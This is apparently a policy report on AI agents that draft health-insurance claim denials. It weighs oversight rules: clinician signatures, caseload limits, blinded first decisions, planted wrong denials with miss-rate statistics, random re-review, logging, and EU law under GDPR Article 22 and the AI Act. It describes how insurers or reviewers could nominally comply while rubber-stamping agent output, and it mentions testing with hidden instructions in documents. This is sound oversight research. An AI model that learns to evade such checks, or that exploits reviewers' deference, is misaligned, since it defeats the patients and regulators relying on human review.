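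Agents could also change which claims an insurer questions. WNS-HealthHelp put the cost of a human review at $50 to $100, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $6.47 per task in χ-Bench. Cigna used bulk denials for tests that were too cheap to justify an individual review. An agent could read the medical record for every such test for a few dollars each, which might prevent some of the denials that PxDx produced. But insurers would also find it profitable to look for reasons to deny small claims that they now pay without question.

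### What agents could improve

An agent can read every page of a patient's records, which a case manager with 40 patients can't do, so it might find a nursing note about an infected wound that a hurried reviewer would miss. In Lieberthal and colleagues' study, two clinicians checked the facts that the model had extracted from synthetic files and rated their accuracy at least 4 out of 5 in every category. Cohere Health, the WISeR reviewer in Texas, reports that its AI assistant lets clinicians complete some hospital requests nearly 50% faster. That would be a benefit if they spent less time searching, but the figure doesn't show whether they also read less.

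People apply the same terms inconsistently, too. In InsClaimBench, two experts who judged the same claims disagreed on about 8.5% of the rules. An agent could treat similar claims more alike, but this depends on the model. In χ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 41.3% of utilization reviews on an average attempt and 40.0% on all three attempts, so it nearly always succeeded or failed on the same cases. GPT-5.5 completed 32.0% on an average attempt but only 12.0% on all three, so its result often depended on the attempt. When a consistent agent is wrong, however, it will make the same mistake for everyone in the same situation.

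Patients and their doctors can use the same technology to contest a denial. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, built a tool that retrieves a patient's notes, lab results and medications and has a language model compare them with the insurer's criteria for a drug. Staff can set it to an earlier date to prepare an appeal. In BABA-Bench, agents had to deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers on a patient's behalf, work that many sick people can't do themselves. Since so few patients appeal, even an imperfect assistant could help many who would otherwise give up.

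Language models already write the medical part of prior authorization requests well. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models averaged above 97% on letters for 45 physician-validated scenarios, and the researchers detected no clinical hallucinations. The letters were weaker on the administrative details that insurers require, and those weaknesses could still lead to a denial.

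## Which oversight requirements would hold

UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna all say that doctors make or approve their medical denials, so a rule that only required a doctor's involvement would change little at any of them. A useful requirement is one that an insurer would fail if its doctors signed whatever the software drafted. The two most promising requirements by that standard test the doctors' work directly. In one, an outside tester plants wrong denials among a doctor's ordinary cases, and in the other, independent doctors re-decide a random sample of cases. The cost estimates below assume that an hour of a doctor's time costs $150.

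### A clinician's signature

Requiring a named clinician to sign every denial would prevent denials that nobody sees. According to KFF, the Labor Department alleged that UMR issued denials through an automated process without human review. But the rule would not have stopped the PxDx denials, because a doctor signed each one. Signing reportedly took 1.2 seconds per denial, which costs about five cents. An insurer can therefore comply without opening any files.

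The signature has some legal value because it identifies a person whom lawyers and regulators can question, but there is little sign that it makes that person more careful. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling doctors they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy.

### A minimum time or a maximum caseload

A regulator could require an average of ten minutes on each medical necessity denial, or limit a doctor to 48 of them in an eight-hour day. Either rule would have stopped bulk signing at Cigna, where one director reportedly signed 121,000 denials in two months. Under the daily limit, a doctor could sign about 2,000 in that time, so Cigna would have needed about 60 doctors to issue the same number.

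The caseload limit is easier to enforce than a minimum review time because a regulator only has to count signatures. A timer can run while the doctor answers email. An insurer could meet the caseload limit by hiring more doctors who sign without reading, but this would cost almost as much as real reviews, which removes most of the reason to cheat.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied roughly 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Having a doctor spend ten minutes on each denial would take about 320 full-time doctors and cost around $100 million a year, or $2 for each request the insurers received. The insurers already pay for part of that time.

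There is little evidence that extra time helps reviewers catch errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up correct judgments about as often without time pressure as with it. A time rule gives reviewers the chance to read the file, but it can't show whether reading it improved their decisions.

### Recording the doctor's judgment before showing the draft

Under this rule, the doctor reads the patient's record and enters a decision with a reason before seeing the agent's draft. The software locks that first answer and logs any later change. This could help the doctor notice facts the draft omits. But the trials give the rule mixed support, since the dermatology doctors answered first and still often deferred to CORA's mistakes.

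An insurer could weaken the rule by giving the doctor an AI-written summary in place of the record. The referral itself can also reveal the agent's recommendation, which is a harder problem. If the agent approves the easy requests and sends doctors only those it would deny, the doctors know it recommends denial even when its draft is hidden. The insurer would have to mix in requests that the agent would have approved. Adding one for every proposed denial would keep doctors from guessing the recommendation, but it would double their workload.

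Having a doctor review claims without seeing the agent's draft is expensive for every case but reasonable for a sample of perhaps 5%. If a doctor agrees with 60% of the agent's proposed denials when the draft is hidden and 98% when it is visible, the doctor is probably deferring to the agent, although some drafts may point to evidence the doctor missed.

### Letting the agent approve but not deny

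Many insurers say they already work this way. The rule prevents the same unattended denials as a signature rule, and it also gives many patients a faster answer. But an insurer can withhold care or money without formally denying anything:

- It can delay, as some of the WISeR companies did.
- It can keep asking for documents until the patient gives up.
- It can dismiss requests without reviewing them for medical necessity, as Innovaccer did in Ohio.
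- It can pay too little, or approve a cheaper treatment than the doctor ordered.

To close these gaps, a regulator could treat anything short of full approval by the deadline as a denial that needs the same review. Nebraska addresses delay by counting a request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline, and a regulator could also require insurers to request all missing documents at once. Default approval would, however, let through some requests for care the patient doesn't need.

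The insurer also decides how readily the agent approves claims. An agent that approved almost none would still comply with the rule, even though it would send nearly every patient's claim to a doctor with a recommendation to deny it.

### Pay and targets that do not depend on denials

A broad rule on pay would have barred both naviHealth's 1% target and the WISeR payment formula. It would have to cover targets for days of care as well as the number of denials, because the two can have the same effect. It should also cover savings, speed, appeals and agreement with the software, and apply to both vendors and employees.

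An insurer could comply on paper by paying its vendor a flat fee, but renew the contract only if spending fell. Managers could also communicate a target without writing it down. The insurer would still save money on every denial that stood. The rule would cost little to administer, but reviewers would have less reason to look for waste, and a flat fee per case encourages them to rush. Basing part of their pay on accuracy on planted cases would reduce both problems.

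The evidence for such a rule comes from documents and former employees, not experiments. The WISeR companies' approval rates also differ widely, which suggests that pay isn't the only influence.

### Full logs and regulators' access

A full log for a claim agent would record the model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, each draft, the records the doctor opened and every change to the decision. The insurer should also keep old versions of the system working. An examiner could then rerun a disputed case, or change one fact, such as whether the patient lives with a relative, and see whether the recommendation changes.

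If patients could request claim records, Suzanne Kisting-Leung might have learned before she sued that PxDx had not processed her claim. The records might also have shown who or what accused Kristen Mendyk of fraud in Michigan. Keeping them for ten years would be sensible, because the Labor Department's suit against UMR concerned denials up to eight years old, and Cigna disputes whether it sent one patient a letter in 2016.

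Storing the logs would be cheap, but they would contain medical records and need strong protection. An insurer could comply with the rule only formally if its doctors clicked through every page without reading it, or if the regulator had nobody to examine the logs. Even a complete log may not show why the agent reached its decision.

### Automatic outside review of some denials

Medicare Advantage already has a partial version of this safeguard. An insurer that upholds its own denial on appeal must forward the case to an independent reviewer, but the patient has to file the first appeal. Making independent review automatic would remove that step for denials that can quickly do lasting harm, such as a refusal of urgent care or an end to a nursing-home stay. Frances Walter might have had an independent decision within days instead of after more than a year.

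If each outside review costs $400, an insurer that issues 75,000 denials a year would pay $30 million to have every denial reviewed and $600,000 to have 2% reviewed. The insurer could try to keep cases out of review by calling the denials administrative, or send the reviewer only the AI agent's summary. The regulator should therefore select cases by the type of care, whatever reason the insurer gives, and let the patient's doctor add records. Coverage also has to continue during the review, or the patient may go home before the reviewer decides.

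The best evidence for outside review is the federal inspector general's sample of Medicare Advantage denials, 13% of which were wrongful. A safeguard that depends on patients appealing will miss most such errors.

### Planted cases with known wrong denials

An insurer could meet every requirement described so far and still have doctors who miss most of the agent's errors. Planting cases with known errors among the claims they review directly measures how many they miss. Airport security agencies do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to baggage X-rays.

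The tester starts with a closed case in which independent doctors agreed that the plan should cover the care. They hide the patient's identity and write a denial in the agent's usual style with one known error, such as leaving out a nurse's note about an infected wound. The draft appears among the reviewing doctor's ordinary cases. If the doctor signs it, the tester's software holds the letter and records a miss. Some planted denials must be correct, because otherwise a doctor who approved every request would get a perfect score. Using both kinds of case shows how often the doctor catches wrong denials and how often they reverse correct ones, which the override rate combines into one number.

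Suppose a reviewer misses none of 60 wrong denials. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of that result is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. With no misses in *n* cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Wrong denials planted | Missed | Upper limit for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
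| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Requiring each doctor to score perfectly on 60 cases would be too strict, because a doctor who misses only 2% of errors would still miss at least one of the 60 about 70% of the time. Identifying a doctor who signs everything takes far fewer cases, since one who catches half of all errors would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand tests.

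Testing the doctors as a group takes fewer cases than testing each one, but it can hide individual doctors who miss errors. If one doctor in ten signs everything and the others catch 95% of errors, the group still catches 85.5%.

Sixty planted test cases add about 0.5% to the yearly work of a doctor who decides 48 cases a day. Building the cases is harder, because KFF notes that several states, including Maryland, forbid companies doing utilization review from using patient data beyond its intended purpose. The tester would need legal authority to use patient data, or files that nobody could trace to a patient.

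The result also depends on which errors the tester plants. For example, a doctor might catch every misquoted policy but miss every omitted note. The experiments with radiologists and dermatology doctors used much the same method and exposed low catch rates, which shows that the method can work. But those doctors knew they were in a study, and none of the experiments tested insurers' reviewers during their normal work.

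### Re-reviewing denials that nobody appealed

The best source of realistic errors is the insurer's own denials. Each month, a contractor would draw a random sample of new denials and give the full records to independent doctors, who would see neither the agent's draft nor the insurer's decision. Two doctors would judge each file, and a third would settle disagreements. Sampling new denials lets the contractor correct errors promptly and check later which patients appealed. Waiting until the appeal deadline has passed would be simpler, but some patients would go months without care they were owed.

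This would measure the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the number missing from the nH Predict dispute. Suppose the doctors re-review 400 unappealed denials and find 52 wrong, or 13%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 17%. If two doctors each spent half an hour on every file, the sample would cost about $60,000.

Re-review alone can't show whether the agent or the doctors need fixing, but it can if the insurer also has results from planted cases. Let *w* be the share of the agent's draft denials that are wrong, *c* the doctors' catch rate and *f* the share of correct denials they mistakenly reverse. The share of issued denials that are wrong is:

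*w*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

If re-review finds that 13% of the denials that passed human review were wrong, and planted cases show that reviewers catch 40% of wrong drafts (*c*) and reject 5% of correct ones (*f*), then about 19% of the agent's drafts were wrong. If *c* were 90%, about 59% of the drafts would have been wrong. Better reviewers could prevent many of the remaining errors when the catch rate is 40%. At 90%, reviewers have little room to improve, and the insurer should stop using the agent for these denials. The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

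An insurer could try to shrink the sample by classifying denials as withdrawn or dismissed requests, so the contractor should draw the sample from all requests that didn't end in full approval.

### Who should run the tests

An insurer that writes its own test can choose easy errors or give the suspicious cases to its best doctors. The regulator should therefore hire the contractor and pay it from a fee on all insurers. Allstate's settlement over Colossus is a modest precedent, since it paid to train state examiners to review claims software. For self-insured plans, the Labor Department would need to take on the regulator's role, or employers could require the tests in their contracts with claims companies.

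The contractor can test the doctor alone by planting a finished draft. To test the agent and the doctor together, it can send a fictional patient's request through a cooperating clinic. A patient with no earlier claims would stand out, so the file needs a believable history. A few technical staff at the insurer must know which patients are fictional so they can keep those patients out of the payment system, but these staff should have no contact with the reviewers or the agent's developers.

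The contractor should run tests all year, using new cases and retiring each one before its answer can spread. It can also compare review times. If doctors spend nine minutes on planted cases and forty seconds on the rest, they have probably learned to recognize the tests.

Reviewing doctors should know that the tests exist and be told afterwards what they missed, since they otherwise get little feedback. An insurer that fired them for every miss would push them to reverse correct denials too, which would show up in the planted cases where the denial was correct.

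### Europe's test of how much the machine influenced the decision

Most of the American state laws depend on who made the decision, while European data protection law puts more weight on how much the machine's output influenced it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

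The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank usually couldn't, because it lacked the information.

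If a vendor's agent drafted denials and an insurer signed nearly all of them, a European patient could argue that each draft was already a decision. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an agent and a doctor in the same company, because the judges stressed that three parties were involved. In that case, the patient could still cite guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, which say a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

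Article 22 of the GDPR allows a company to use automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decisions use health data, the company also needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. The person must be able to contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

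Like the override rate, the SCHUFA test cannot reliably distinguish rubber-stamping from careful review, because careful doctors will also agree with an accurate agent almost every time.

Article 22 remains in force but may change. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the European Commission proposed moving away from the article's prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which the two will negotiate.

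### Whether the AI Act covers claims

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. It requires developers to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

Private insurers' claims software mostly falls outside that group, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Act's list includes systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, but the Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or deciding how much to pay, is a different task. Software that refuses a hospital stay is therefore generally not high-risk, even though software that prices the same health policy is. The entry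 also doesn't cover car or home insurance.

Public programs are treated differently. A system is high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses it to decide on essential benefits, including healthcare. The European Commission counts software that only flags sickness-benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, because the extra scrutiny can delay or suspend payment. On that reasoning, a European program like WISeR would probably be high-risk, and so would the sorting alleged in *Huskey* if a public authority did it.

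Under its draft guidelines, the Commission would exempt a system that summarizes medical reports only if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition is sensible for any claim agent. The Commission also wrote that a developer can't classify a system as low risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

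Even the systems on the list have more time to comply. The EU amended the Act through a regulation dated July 8, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk rules for listed uses now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready by then.

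### The case for less human review

A well-tested agent might decide better than a hurried doctor, in which case mandatory review would add errors and delay. The experiments partly support this objection, since CORA alone was right more often than the doctors who used it. Suppose only 1% of a better agent's denials are wrong, and its reviewers catch errors and reverse correct answers at the same rates as the doctors who used CORA. They would mistakenly reverse about 30 denials for every wrongful one they caught. If the denials were for $200 blood tests, the insurer would spend about $6,000 on tests it didn't owe to spare one patient a $200 bill. Catching one wrongful denial of a cancer drug could be worth far more.

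The available evidence doesn't yet show that an agent can deny claims this accurately. The models in InsClaimBench made far more wrong payout decisions than the experts. Newer models would probably do better, but an insurer would need to show that they are accurate enough on real claim files.

It could do so without risk to patients. The agent and the doctors would each decide the same requests, and only the doctors' decisions would take effect. Independent doctors would judge both sets of decisions without knowing which were the agent's. The 3 ÷ *n* limit applies to the agent's errors too, but comparing two error rates takes larger samples. Reliably distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 4% one would take roughly 1,100 denials in each group, if the groups were separate.

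The results would have to hold for each type of care and for patients with unusual combinations of illnesses, because an agent can do well on average and still often be wrong about one group. The test should include documents with hidden instructions, and the insurer should repeat it after every significant change to the model. Random re-review would have to continue afterwards, since the doctors would no longer be there to catch errors.

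Reducing review makes the most sense for claims where the records are enough to decide, the sum is small and a later payment can fully correct a mistake, such as exact duplicate bills and claims for dates after a policy ended. Review could be reduced next for some inexpensive medical tests, if the insurer protected patients from the bill during a dispute. It should be reduced last for urgent care, decisions to end a stay and exclusions with exceptions, because these depend more on individual facts and a patient may not recover from the delay.

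### A worked set of requirements for draft denials

The following set of requirements is inferred from the evidence, and no regulator has adopted it. It assumes an insurer that receives a million prior authorization requests a year. The insurer's agent approves 900,000 and drafts 100,000 denials for 20 doctors to review.

1. The agent can approve requests but can't refuse them. Anything less than full approval by the deadline counts as a denial, and a request that the insurer hasn't decided by then counts as approved.
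2. A doctor with suitable expertise reads the patient's own record before each denial and decides no more than 48 cases a day. The letter names the doctor and discloses that an agent drafted it.
3. For a random 5% of drafts, the doctor decides before seeing the draft. The insurer mixes in an equal number of requests that the agent would have approved.
4. No one's pay, target or contract depends on denials, savings, days of care, speed or agreement with the agent.
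5. The insurer keeps full logs and working copies of old versions for ten years, and the regulator can inspect them at any time.
6. Each year, the regulator's contractor plants 60 wrong and 60 correct denials for each doctor and re-reviews 400 random denials.
7. An outside reviewer automatically examines every refusal of urgent care and every decision to end a stay, and any existing coverage continues in the meantime.
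8. If the doctors miss more than 20% of the planted errors, or re-review finds that more than 5% of denials were wrong, the agent stops drafting denials for the types of care affected until it and the doctors pass a new test. The insurer also repeats the tests after each significant change to the model.

The limits in the last item are judgments about acceptable harm, and a regulator could reasonably choose others. The doctors' miss rates in the experiments were far above the 20% limit, so some insurers might fail at first.

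The table estimates the yearly cost, assuming ten minutes per review, 300 new test files at $1,000 each, and automatic outside review of 1,600 denials at $400 each. It excludes software and storage costs.

| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Doctors review 100,000 drafts | $2,500,000 |
| Doctors review 5,000 added requests for the sample with hidden drafts | $125,000 |
| The contractor builds the test files | $300,000 |
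| Doctors review 2,400 planted cases | $60,000 |
| Independent doctors re-review 400 denials | $60,000 |
| Outside reviewers examine 1,600 denials | $640,000 |
| Total | $3,685,000 |

The total cost is about $3.70 per request, including about 55 cents for the planted cases, the re-review and the sample with hidden drafts. The largest item is the time doctors spend on the drafts. Insurers that properly review every denial already pay for that time.
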